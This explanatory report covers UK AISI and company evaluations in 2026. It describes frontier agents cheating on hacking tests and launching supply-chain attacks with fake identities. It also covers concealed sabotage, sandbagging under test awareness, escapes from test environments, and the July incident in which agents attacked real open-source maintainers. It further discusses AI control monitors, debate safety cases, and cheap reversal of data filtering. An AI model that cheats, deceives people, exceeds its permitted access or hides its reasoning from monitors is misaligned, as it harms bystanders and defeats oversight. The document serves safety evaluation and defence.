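### Cheating on cyber tasks

Safeguards against misuse do little if the model itself breaks the rules during a legitimate task. The UK institute studied this in its "capture the flag" hacking tests, whose rules limit the agent to part of the system. It did not prompt the models to cheat. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, counts an action as cheating if it takes a shortcut to the goal by going outside the task's scope or breaking its rules.

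A language model read the full record of each run to look for cheating. The researchers adjusted it to reduce false alarms and checked it against cases that people had found by hand. It can still miss cases, so the rates are minimums. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives the rates for 475 runs of each model. The intervals in the table treat the runs as independent, but runs of the same task probably resemble one another, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger.

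| Model | Runs with attempted cheating | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 11% to 18% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | 10% to 16% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 9% to 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 7% to 12% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | 6% to 11% |

All five models attempted to cheat. The gap between the highest and lowest rates is probably not due to chance, but most of the smaller gaps could be. Cheating rates did not consistently rise or fall with capability, and the institute thinks the details of a model's training matter more than its capability.

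Some models searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked computers that were not the target or probed the testing software for the answer. In one task that was impossible because of a setup error, a model tried to get into the institute's own test infrastructure and set off a security alert.

Asking the models afterwards did not reliably detect cheating. They described their actions as wrong less than half the time, and sometimes they may really have misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning, the notes a model produces while working, often did not mention the cheating. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

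Cheating distorts capability scores whether or not the models meant to deceive anyone, which the institute does not claim. According to Forkast, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours with cheating counted as failure, and the UK institute says cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation. The American centre, CAISI, also found agents looking up solutions and exploiting the scoring in its tests. As far as the UK institute's staff know from reading transcripts, undetected cheating has not inflated their published results, but they cannot rule it out.

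### Sabotage of safety research

AI companies increasingly use their own models for research, including research on making later models safe. A model that secretly did this work badly could weaken the safety training of later models or put errors into the systems that monitor them. The UK institute therefore tests models as research agents in a simulated AI company.

AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (April 2026) tested four Claude models, including pre-release versions of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. The 297 scenarios varied the purpose and method of the research, and whether it threatened the tested model's own continued operation. Each scenario required the model to complete a whole task without human help. Other models graded the records, and people reviewed them.

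The institute found no case in which a model started to sabotage the research. Automated graders flagged some cases, but human reviewers attributed these to grading errors. The two newest models hardly ever refused to help with safety research, whereas earlier models often refused. If a model went through each of the 297 scenarios once, finding no sabotage would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1% in scenarios like these.

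A second test measured how often a model continues sabotage that is already under way. The researchers had another model write realistic records of an agent sabotaging its work. They cut these records off at various points and gave them to the tested model as its own history, and it could then correct the damage or continue. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, compared with 4% for Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Opus 4.6 and 0% for Opus 4.7.

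Mythos Preview was also more likely to hide what it was doing, though the institute does not know why. When it continued sabotage after a history that included reasoning about sabotage, its reasoning contradicted its visible work in 65% of cases, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

The continuation test is weaker evidence about ordinary use, because a model's history will rarely contain a half-finished act of sabotage. This could happen when one model takes over work from another. The institute is still studying whether a model that continues sabotage is also more likely to start it.

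### GPT-6 Astra in a simulated network

For GPT-6 Astra, the UK institute built a test from recent real incidents in which models had carried out supply-chain attacks on open-source software projects. In such an attack, someone slips harmful code into a component that other people build into their own software. The simulated agent had to solve a difficult hacking task after earlier attempts had failed. The agent appeared to have internet access by accident, but it had no connection to any real system. Other language models produced the replies from websites, developers and computers, and the researchers had turned off the filters meant to block such attacks.

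Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that 29.2% of Astra's runs included a completed supply-chain attack. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never completed one. Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

OpenAI's system card, first published more than three weeks before the institute's own account, gives a different figure of 60 out of 499 runs (12%). The two figures may cover different sets of runs or count different actions, so they should not be averaged. The card's figure is useful because it can be compared with a control, in which the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly and the behaviour appeared in only 2 of 500 runs (0.4%). The clearer instructions cut the rate about 30-fold but did not eliminate the behaviour.

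Astra often asked for permission, which the two older models never did. It received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval. In some of these cases, it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was automatic. Vague instructions can explain part of the result, but they are a weaker excuse where Astra had recognised that nobody had answered.

In OpenAI's own tests, by contrast, Astra behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking problems and planted a tempting target outside the permitted area. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target 55.4% of the time, while Astra never did. Astra also stopped more often when it met a warning or an access restriction. The two sets of results are compatible if Astra learned to leave some kinds of forbidden target alone but not others.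 OpenAI warns that its test used only two planted services and is weak evidence about other tasks. A single ranking of the two models by how aligned they are would hide this difference.

The UK institute's test has a similar limitation, because the institute based it on failures people had already seen. The institute calls finding entirely new kinds of failure an urgent and open problem. It also ran its sabotage scenarios on Astra and found no sabotage.

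### When a model suspects a test

A model that detects a test may behave better than it would in real work, much as drivers tend to slow down for a speed camera. It may also behave worse if it treats the test as a simulation in which no one can get hurt. Testers cannot tell from the behaviour alone which has happened.

In the April sabotage study, all four models could reliably tell the institute's scenarios from real use when asked to. They may not have thought about this during the tests, but their ability to do so makes the finding of no sabotage less reassuring. In the supply-chain test, Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only when it knew that the targets were fake, the results would be much weaker evidence of danger. But in earlier incidents, models from other companies wrongly described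 parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their limits, so a model that attacks only targets it believes are fake could still attack real ones.

Apollo Research measures how often a model's written reasoning shows that it suspects a test. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gives a rate of 22.1%, up from 17.3% for an early version of GPT-5.4. In later tests at a higher reasoning setting, the rate was 27.7% for GPT-5.5 and 41.1% for GPT-6 Astra, rising to 50.6% at Astra's highest setting. Apollo had only three days to test Astra, and it concluded that the low rates of bad behaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

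In one test, Apollo checked whether GPT-5.5 would sandbag, or underperform on purpose, when given a reason to score below 50%. It scored 99.6%, so it did not sandbag. But in 52% of these runs, its reasoning showed that it suspected a test of its alignment, and in some it named the kind of test. It never showed this suspicion in the control runs, which gave it no reason to score badly. The good result is therefore hard to interpret, because the model may have been honest or may have scored well because it suspected a test.

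Researchers can exclude runs in which a model mentions a test and see whether the result changes. When OpenAI did this while comparing Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on simulated office work, Astra's advantage remained about the same. But this method catches only suspicions that the model writes down. OpenAI also found that Astra had more control over its written reasoning than earlier models and could do more without writing any. If this trend continues, reading that reasoning will be less useful.

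### From a simulated rate to ordinary use

Even if a model never suspected a test, its rate of bad behaviour in a simulation would differ from the rate in ordinary use. Testers choose situations likely to produce the behaviour, because a random sample of everyday tasks might contain none of it. To estimate how often it happens in practice, they would also need to know how often such situations occur. If one job in 10,000 resembled the supply-chain test and the model attacked in 12% of those, there would be 12 attacks per million jobs, though working safeguards would stop some of them. Nobody has a reliable figure for how common such jobs are.

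OpenAI's simulated office work is closer to ordinary use. The company took 54,218 real coding tasks from its own staff, replayed each conversation up to a certain point and let the new model take the next turn. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's turns (0.063%) and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's (0.135%). In one case, Astra took a password-like key from a running service and used it to read staff messages without asking.

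These rates are far below those in the supply-chain test, although the two tests count different things. At a rate of 0.063%, a million similar tasks would still produce about 630 flags. The figure also applies only to OpenAI's own programmers, who may give the model different work and more access than outside customers do. The simulation was also imperfect. When another model had to pick the real record from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, whereas it would have chosen a perfect imitation about 50% of the time.

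## Keeping dangerous tests contained

To find out what a model can do in a realistic hacking test, testers turn off its filters and run it as an agent with hacking software, a large budget and sometimes an internet connection. Such an agent can also attack computers that have nothing to do with the test, as happened to the UK institute in July 2026.

### The July 2026 incident

The institute was comparing an existing cyber range with a new one, using a total of 122 runs across seven models. Each agent had to break into the simulated systems and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Staff allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and turned off the developers' filters against hacking.

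On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* adds that they cut off all users' access to the models later that day and briefed the NCSC. The first investigation, reported in AISI's *Incident Report* on 4 August, found that agents in 10 of the runs had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet since 25 July, some of them aimed at real people.

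The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic restricts to approved organisations. The agent searched the internet for anything connected to the exercise, found a real open-source software project, and wrongly concluded that it offered a way into the simulated network. It proposed a change to the project containing malicious code and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. It also tried to get malicious instructions to other people's AI coding tools. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), the attempt lasted 34 hours.

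Agents also affected one another's runs. One left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with accounts they could use, and later agents found and used them. GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions came from a single run. OpenAI (2026) reports that Sol reused a login token that another company's agent had left in public and opened accounts with outside services. It also exposed to the internet a server in its test environment that held attack code meant for the range, but the setup did not work.

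### What the rates mean

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, but most of these were part of one agent's continuous effort, so counting actions exaggerates how often the behaviour arose. The number of runs in which it happened at least once is a better measure.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% exact interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
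| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1% to 15% |
| The five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between Mythos 5 and Sol only about 2% of the time if the runs had been independent. They were not, because some agents built on what others had left behind. The Hacker News also points out that the institute has not shown it tested the two models under matching conditions.

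The rates also do not apply to ordinary use. Customers do not normally get a model without filters, tell it to break into a network and leave it alone for days with open internet access. The institute says it cannot yet tell how likely models are to behave this way in other settings.

### The causes and what limited the harm

The institute traced the incident partly to its own choices. It had left internet access open, although it used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. Nobody had built a real-time monitor for the runs, so the alert came from general security monitoring about three days after the activity began. With the filters off, nothing on the developers' side blocked the attacks either.

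The setup and instructions were also faulty. In some runs, a setup error led the agent to conclude that it could solve the task only by going beyond the intended scope. OpenAI says the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but the institute had not told the agents what they could do on the open internet. The institute had thought that models trained to behave well might not need such instructions. Some agents went out of bounds even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly, so these faults do not fully explain the agents' behavior.

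AISI found no evidence of real-world harm and gives much of the credit to people outside the institute. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment and warned others, and the maintainer refused to accept it. No agent tried to break out of the sandbox, the closed environment that separates a test from the institute's other systems, but this is only mildly reassuring because the agents already had the internet access they needed. The institute says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

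### Whether the institute should have foreseen it

The software developer Simon Willison (2026) was surprised that the institute had not restricted the agents' network access, and called the attacks "entirely unsurprising" once the filters were off too. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* praised the institute's 35-page technical report as thorough, but asked why the institute had run such a test without better live monitoring four days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test. After the incidents, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, also said that detecting a problem after the fact would not be enough.

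The institute's own work supports the critics. On 21 July, four days before the runs began, it reported cheating in all its cyber evaluations, including attacks on computers outside the permitted area. In April, UK AISI described how an agent inside one of its sandboxes worked out which organisation was running it and inferred who a human operator was.

The institute concedes much of this in its reply. It says open internet access was common practice in such tests and that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models, but that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. It also says it did not expect agents to deceive real people. That is a reasonable defence for not anticipating the deception, since it had never seen agents deceive real people before, but a weak one for the lack of a monitor, because it already knew that agents went out of bounds.

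### Why the model attacked real people

During the attack, Mythos 5 often described the people it was targeting as part of the exercise. If this was an honest mistake, clearer evidence that they were real should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at the institute tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026). On long tasks, an agent works from summaries of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. They then either let the model continue, with software simulating the internet's replies, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

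After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it went back to the task, it kept attacking in every run, even with all 16 additions. The researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs (12%).

The model's reasons were often bad. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Random mistakes would probably have sometimes favoured the opposite conclusion. This pattern supports the researchers' hypothesis of "motivated reasoning", in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way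 lets it carry on with the task.

The problem was worst in Mythos 5, but other models had it too. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which may have behaved better partly because it suspected that the experiment was testing its alignment. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic ran its own replays of the UK incident, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of them, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

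These experiments do not establish the cause, because they covered only cybersecurity tasks and a model's written reasoning may not show what drove its actions. In October the institute was giving METR the transcripts for an independent review, but METR had not published one by early December.

### Similar incidents at the companies

In three other cases that came to light that summer, nobody had intended the agents to have internet access, but the cause differed. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated internal test through a previously unknown software flaw. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigated about 1,200 agents active from 7 to 13 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents found a universal way to cheat on the test within four hours, then worked together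 for days to get the scoring system to accept it.

The other two cases came from Irregular, which had connected a test to the internet by mistake. OpenAI's models attacked a real website because the site's address matched the name of a fictional target. Anthropic found that its models had gained access to real systems in four incidents, all in tests built by one outside partner. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces its customers' disclosures to a single evaluation scenario.

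The accidental connections did more damage than the UK institute's deliberate one. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. The model then used login details from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded a real company's user data and deleted records.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it had called them closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. After more analysis, it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased and that it should not have relied so heavily on their stated beliefs. A monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning would have missed the package attack, because the reasoning would have led the monitor to treat the attack as part of a simulation. Anthropic's newer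 live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught this kind of behaviour in tests.

### The pause and the changes

After the incident, the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised to make three changes before resuming them. Staff would have to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. Live monitors would watch each run and flag or block actions outside its scope. Test designers would assume that the agent might exceed its instructions, and they would limit the possible damage in advance and check that the intended solution worked.

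On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that the institute had made all three changes, with help from the NCSC, and could resume most of its evaluations. It called this only the first phase of the work. The institute had also begun searching old tests for similar behaviour, and had scanned about 40,000 transcripts by August, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

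The institute promised to run future evaluations without internet access unless staff can justify access. Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5* reports the promise without this exception. The institute kept its Zero Energy range offline, and the results it published in December show that it was again testing hacking with the filters off.

This pause was separate from another interruption to the testing of new models. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* explains that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from using such models. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed on 12 October that testing had resumed.

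### Checks for any evaluator

Other governments and companies drew similar lessons. On 16 October the US centre, the National Security Agency and the American cybersecurity agency published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, they include keeping a strict list of permitted network connections, testing the controls by attacking them before anyone relies on them, and setting rules for shutting a test down. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* adds that evaluators should record how they configured every test, so that if they find a fault months later, they can tell which customers it affected.

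These recommendations and the summer's incidents suggest some questions to ask of any evaluator.

| Question | A good answer |
|---|---|
| Can the agent reach the internet? | Only approved addresses, through a monitored gateway, and only if the test needs them |
| How do staff know the isolation works? | They attack it themselves before the test, and check it again after any change |
| Who watches the test? | A live monitor that can block the agent, and the test stops if the monitor fails |
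| Does the agent know its limits? | The instructions state them, but containment works even if the agent ignores them |
| Can the agent solve the task within the rules? | Someone has confirmed that the intended solution works |
| Who accepts the remaining risk? | A named senior person, who reconsiders when a more capable model arrives |
| Could staff trace an old fault? | Yes, from records of every run and its configuration |
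| What happens after an incident? | Staff tell the people affected quickly, publish the findings and let outsiders investigate |

Independent investigations of AI incidents are still rare. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents of agents acting against their users' intentions, escaping from tests or faking results. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to the models involved and their training data.

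Evaluators must also guard against ordinary theft, because they hold credentials for the companies' models. In August 2026 METR (2026) reported that someone had stolen one of its API keys, the codes that let a program use a company's model. METR told the company, and an outside security consultant found no sign that the intruder had gained further access. METR then tightened its rules on keeping credentials on outside devices, began reviewing the security of applications before researchers put them online, and set up alerts for unusual spending on its keys.

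## Developing and funding protections

The UK institute, AISI, develops ways to reduce the dangers that testing reveals, and pays universities, companies and nonprofits to develop more. In March 2025 it warned in *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* that the gap between what models can do and the protections against them was growing fast. Most of the protections it has worked on since are still ideas or laboratory results, and only a few are in use.

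### Why protections lag behind

The institute divides this work into protections against misuse and protections against loss of control. Companies already protect the models they run themselves with a combination of refusals, monitoring and vetted access, but anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without monitoring and train it to stop refusing. Attackers can also hide instructions in a web page or plant material in training data to make an innocent user's agent do what the attackers want.

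Protecting against loss of control requires other methods. One, called AI control, can use a second model to monitor a possibly misaligned one and send suspicious actions to a human auditor. Researchers test such a system by having a red team make a stand-in model misbehave, then checking whether the system detects the misbehavior. AI companies already use monitors of this kind internally.

AISI expects control to become unreliable once models are too capable for human auditors to follow what the models are doing. Safety would then depend on alignment. The institute's alignment team wrote in May 2025 that no known technical protection is reliable for systems beyond roughly human-level general intelligence.

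### From a safety argument to a research grant

The alignment plan that AISI published that month begins with a sketch of a safety case. Researchers write down the argument a developer would need to make for a method of training safe models, including steps that nobody can yet support. They then try to restate each gap in the argument as a well-defined problem in an existing field, such as complexity theory, which studies how much computation a problem requires. The institute looks for specialists in that field, many of whom have never worked on AI safety, and funds them to solve the problem.

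The team reasoned that alignment researchers tend to choose problems that are elegant or easy to test, and may neglect others that the whole argument depends on. A map of the argument shows which problems matter and lets many people work on them at once. The team thought the existing problems alone could occupy ten times as many theorists as were then working on alignment.

The team decided to start with honesty, because many of the ways a misaligned model could cause great harm involve deception. People could ask an honest model whether a plan was dangerous, or use it for further safety research without fearing sabotage. The team looks for proofs that training will produce an honest model if it has enough resources, such as time and reliable human judgements. Experiments on today's models might not show what a much more capable model would do. The team still wants experiments, to check that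 the theory applies to real models.

### What debate would have to prove

The most developed example is debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Irving later became the institute's chief scientist. Companies train models partly by rewarding good answers, but this fails if people can no longer tell which answers are good. In a debate, two AI systems argue over an answer and a human judge rewards the winner. The debaters narrow the dispute step by step to one small claim that the judge can check.

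*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research by inventing results. The model works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and then sends back a report. Staff then reset the data centre. The company would have to establish four claims to show that this arrangement was safe.

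| Claim | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Training has taught the model to debate about as well as possible | The model deliberately avoids some winning strategies, so that training does not reinforce them |
| A model that debates this well gives correct answers nearly all the time | A dishonest debater wins with an argument whose flaw nobody can find, or the human judges are wrong |
| The model stays as accurate in use as it was in training | Real tasks differ from the training tasks |
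| The remaining errors cannot cause a disaster | The model saves its errors for the moments when they do the most damage |

Nobody has a reliable way to establish the first claim. One idea is to stop training one debater and keep training its opponent. If the first debater's results hold up against the stronger opponent, it probably wasn't holding back. The proposed remedy for changing tasks is to continue debate training while the model is in use.

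The fourth claim is difficult because a proof about training usually limits only how often a model is wrong. A model with an error rate of 1% would make about 100 errors in 10,000 answers. Random errors might do little harm, but a scheming model could make all 100 in the experiments that matter most for safety. Buhl and colleagues therefore restrict the argument to settings where a few bad decisions can do only a little damage, which is why the data centre is offline. Parts of the theory of debate now have proofs, but Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could yet use debate to make a strong safety case.

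### Finding the flaw in a long argument

Most of those proofs concern the second claim. Early versions of debate had an obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater could break a false claim into many plausible pieces. Its opponent might know that one of them was wrong but have no practical way to find it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposed that one debater split up the claim and the other only estimate how likely each piece is to be true. The first debater then uses these estimates to choose which piece to dispute.

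This method gives useful answers only when the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the estimates do not overturn the conclusion. The honest debater also needs a complicated strategy, because it may have to adapt to whatever its opponent does. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler version in which honesty is the best strategy whatever the other side does. The first debater, Alice, splits a claim into pieces. The second, Bob, can either dispute one piece or show that the argument is too fragile, in which case Alice loses.

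For example, suppose Alice claims that most of the 99 papers on a subject support an assumption, and lists 66 that do. If there is no such majority, at most 49 papers support the assumption, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17/66 chance, or about 26%, of finding one she is wrong about. After ten independent picks, the chance that he has found none is at most about 5%.

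Alice could make the lie harder to find by saying that only 50 papers support the assumption. One false judgement about a paper would then overturn the majority, and Bob would have only a 1 in 50 chance of picking it. But an argument that depends on all 50 judgements is fragile, and Bob can win by showing this.

Checking a paper may require another debate about the paper's claims. If Bob has at least a 1 in 4 chance of choosing correctly at each of three levels, the chance of reaching a false claim at the bottom is at least (1/4)³, or 1 in 64. Repeating the debate about 190 times would give a 95% chance of catching the lie at least once. If every claim had 99 parts, checking them all would involve 99³, or 970,299, parts.

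In general, if the chance at each level is at least 1/*ρ* and there are *d* levels, the number of debates needed grows in proportion to *ρ*^*d*. Here *ρ* measures how fragile the argument is. Li and colleagues also proved that no other method that uses human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers can do substantially better. Further progress would require assumptions about how people judge.

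The proof does not cover judges who make systematic mistakes. Training would probably require far more judgements than people could provide, so a company might use models to imitate human judges. That could be a problem, because *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that debate led humans, but not weaker models, to correct their judgements. Honesty also does not prevent every harm. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that an honest debater can still reveal information it should have kept private.

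One reader who commented on the alignment plan did not expect debate to work, but thought many of the smaller problems would be useful to solve anyway. A reply agreed that some of the results need to be useful without debate. This is a strength of the plan. For instance, a method for detecting models that hold back in training would help with almost any approach.

### The Alignment Project

The institute pays for much of this outside research through the Alignment Project, a fund it launched in July 2025 with just over £15 million. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first grants in February 2026, along with another £12 million that brought the total to £27 million. More than 800 applicants from 42 countries competed for the 60 grants, which ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged around £450,000. Recipients could also get computing resources.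 According to AISI's *Our priority research areas*, projects had to help either prevent dangerous actions that a model attempts or design models that do not attempt them.

One grant went to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, for a system called Scientist AI. One part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. They communicate in ordinary language so people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to pursue goals of its own as little as possible, which should make it less likely to deceive people.

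The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris lead a project on rules and incentives for AI systems, which includes studying what a system should remember or forget, a choice employers do not have with human staff. A third project, led by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, is testing a training method whose outcomes follow a known probability distribution. If it works on large models, developers might be able to predict what kind of model a training run will produce and steer the run towards a safer model.

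It is too early to expect finished protections from these research projects. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* cites a 2026 paper by Bergemann and colleagues on encouraging honesty and obedience in agents whose preferences and abilities are unknown. The 2026 paper's subject closely matches their project, but it is unclear whether the grant paid for it.

OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the fund, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are also partners. Some of the companies whose models the institute tests are therefore helping to pay for its alignment research funding. Outside experts and a review board assessed the full proposals, which offers some protection against a company steering money towards its own interests.

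In February, the institute said applications for the fund's second round would open that summer. But AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

The Canadian and Australian institutes also contribute to the fund, while the American centre reports weaknesses for companies to fix.

### Removing dangerous data before training

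Developers can filter dangerous material out of a model's training data, so the model never learns it and doesn't need to be trained to refuse. This is one of the few protections that remain after developers publish a model's weights. Two open-weight biology models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, were trained on data that left out many viral sequences.

In 2025 the UK institute, the University of Oxford and the nonprofit research group EleutherAI tested data filtering on language models with 6.9 billion parameters. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reported that earlier protections had failed after a few dozen steps of hostile retraining, while filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps. Stephen Casper, a co-author at the institute, said in the University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly available AI models performing dangerous* (2025) that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous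 capabilities", even after further training attempts.

That now looks too optimistic. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that a retraining run of 10,000 steps costs about $50 in computing. This makes it a much lower barrier than it sounds, though the attacker would still need suitable data and some skill in machine learning.

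Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK institute, then tested filtering on models that learn from the sequences of building blocks in proteins. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. One test measured how well the models predicted the effects of mutations on a protein. From the smallest size to the largest, filtered models improved only 36% as much as unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. Filtering therefore limited the intended ability, especially in larger models, and did almost no damage elsewhere.

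The effect of filtering varied greatly between viruses. Most of the loss came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, while performance on the influenza family hardly changed in the mutation tests. The tests measured prediction, so they do not show how much filtering would hinder someone trying to cause harm.

The researchers then retrained the filtered models on the missing proteins. Even for the largest model, restoring the lost performance cost at most about $80 in computing. UK AISI describes filtering as effective and selective but "not necessarily durable". This wording understates how cheaply someone can undo the protection. A separate team that included Scale AI and Princeton University also found that people could recover harmful knowledge from Evo 2 using common techniques.

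Larger models cost more to retrain, so filtering might be a greater obstacle in much larger ones. The models also learned little about a virus family unless its proteins were in the training data. This suggests that restricting access to the data could work better than filtering alone, but most of the relevant protein data is already public. For now, filtering is a useful extra barrier for biology models, but it is not enough to show that an open-weight model is safe.

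### Rebuilding restricted biology tools

Developers can also protect a dangerous tool by keeping it on their own servers and deciding who may use it. Biosecurity specialists call this managed access. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommends stricter access controls for riskier tools while keeping them available to legitimate scientists. Some developers already withhold code or other details, for safety or commercial reasons.

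Managed access protects little if people can easily rebuild the tool. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* (Righetti, Lukosiute and Black) explains that specialists used to separate two risks: chatbots might give novices dangerous knowledge, and specialised biology models might let experts do things that were previously impossible. Coding agents connect the two, because they could help someone without the expertise modify or build a specialised model.

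*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by the UK institute and SecureBio, tested this on three tools. ProteinMPNN designs a protein sequence to fit a given shape, and RFdiffusion3 generates the shapes. The third is an unnamed commercial tool for designing molecules, whose code has never been public. Each agent worked offline for 12 hours with one graphics processor, the training data, and either the full paper about the tool or only the abstract. The table shows average performance over three attempts as a percentage of the original tool's score.

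| Agent | ProteinMPNN, abstract only | ProteinMPNN, full paper | Commercial tool, full paper | RFdiffusion3, full paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 101.0% | 109.5% | 100.7% | 22.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.1% | 90.5% | 99.5% | Did not build the tool |
| Kimi K3 | 87.1% | 92.0% | 99.2% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 67.9% | 76.7% | 99.9% | 18.2% |

On the first two tools, the agents often matched the original on the chosen measure, and attempts cost less than $20 on average. A score above 100% does not mean the agent built a better tool, because it could focus on that one measure. No agent clearly reproduced RFdiffusion3, the most complex of the three. GPT-5.6 Sol got high scores by returning known protein structures from a list instead of training a model to generate new ones. The 12-hour limit may explain some of these failures, because the original training code also scored zero within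 that time.

Some agents may have remembered ProteinMPNN from their training. An automated review found possible or clear signs of recall in 17 of 24 attempts to rebuild it, but in only 3 of 24 attempts at the commercial tool. The result for the commercial tool is therefore better evidence that agents can rebuild something they have not seen. But the test for that tool mainly measured whether the molecules were chemically valid, which turned out to be easy to achieve and does not show that the molecules would be useful.

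Giving the four agents the full paper instead of the abstract raised their average ProteinMPNN score by only about 8 percentage points, so publishing fewer details would have offered little protection. Refusals by coding agents might help more, since Claude Fable 5 refused the task. But an attacker can choose another agent, and people could train away any refusals in Kimi K3 because it is an open-weight model.

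This laboratory result covers only parts of three tools, and managed access still has some value for complex tools. The researchers also gave the agents the right training data, which an attacker would have to find. They therefore recommend studying tighter control of sensitive data, as Maiwald and colleagues do.

### Finding faults in the institute's own systems

Defenders can use a model's hacking ability too. In July 2026, AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* described a two-week exercise in which staff used several models to look for security faults in a copy of the institute's research platform. The copy contained no real data. The staff assumed the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted to reach other people's work.

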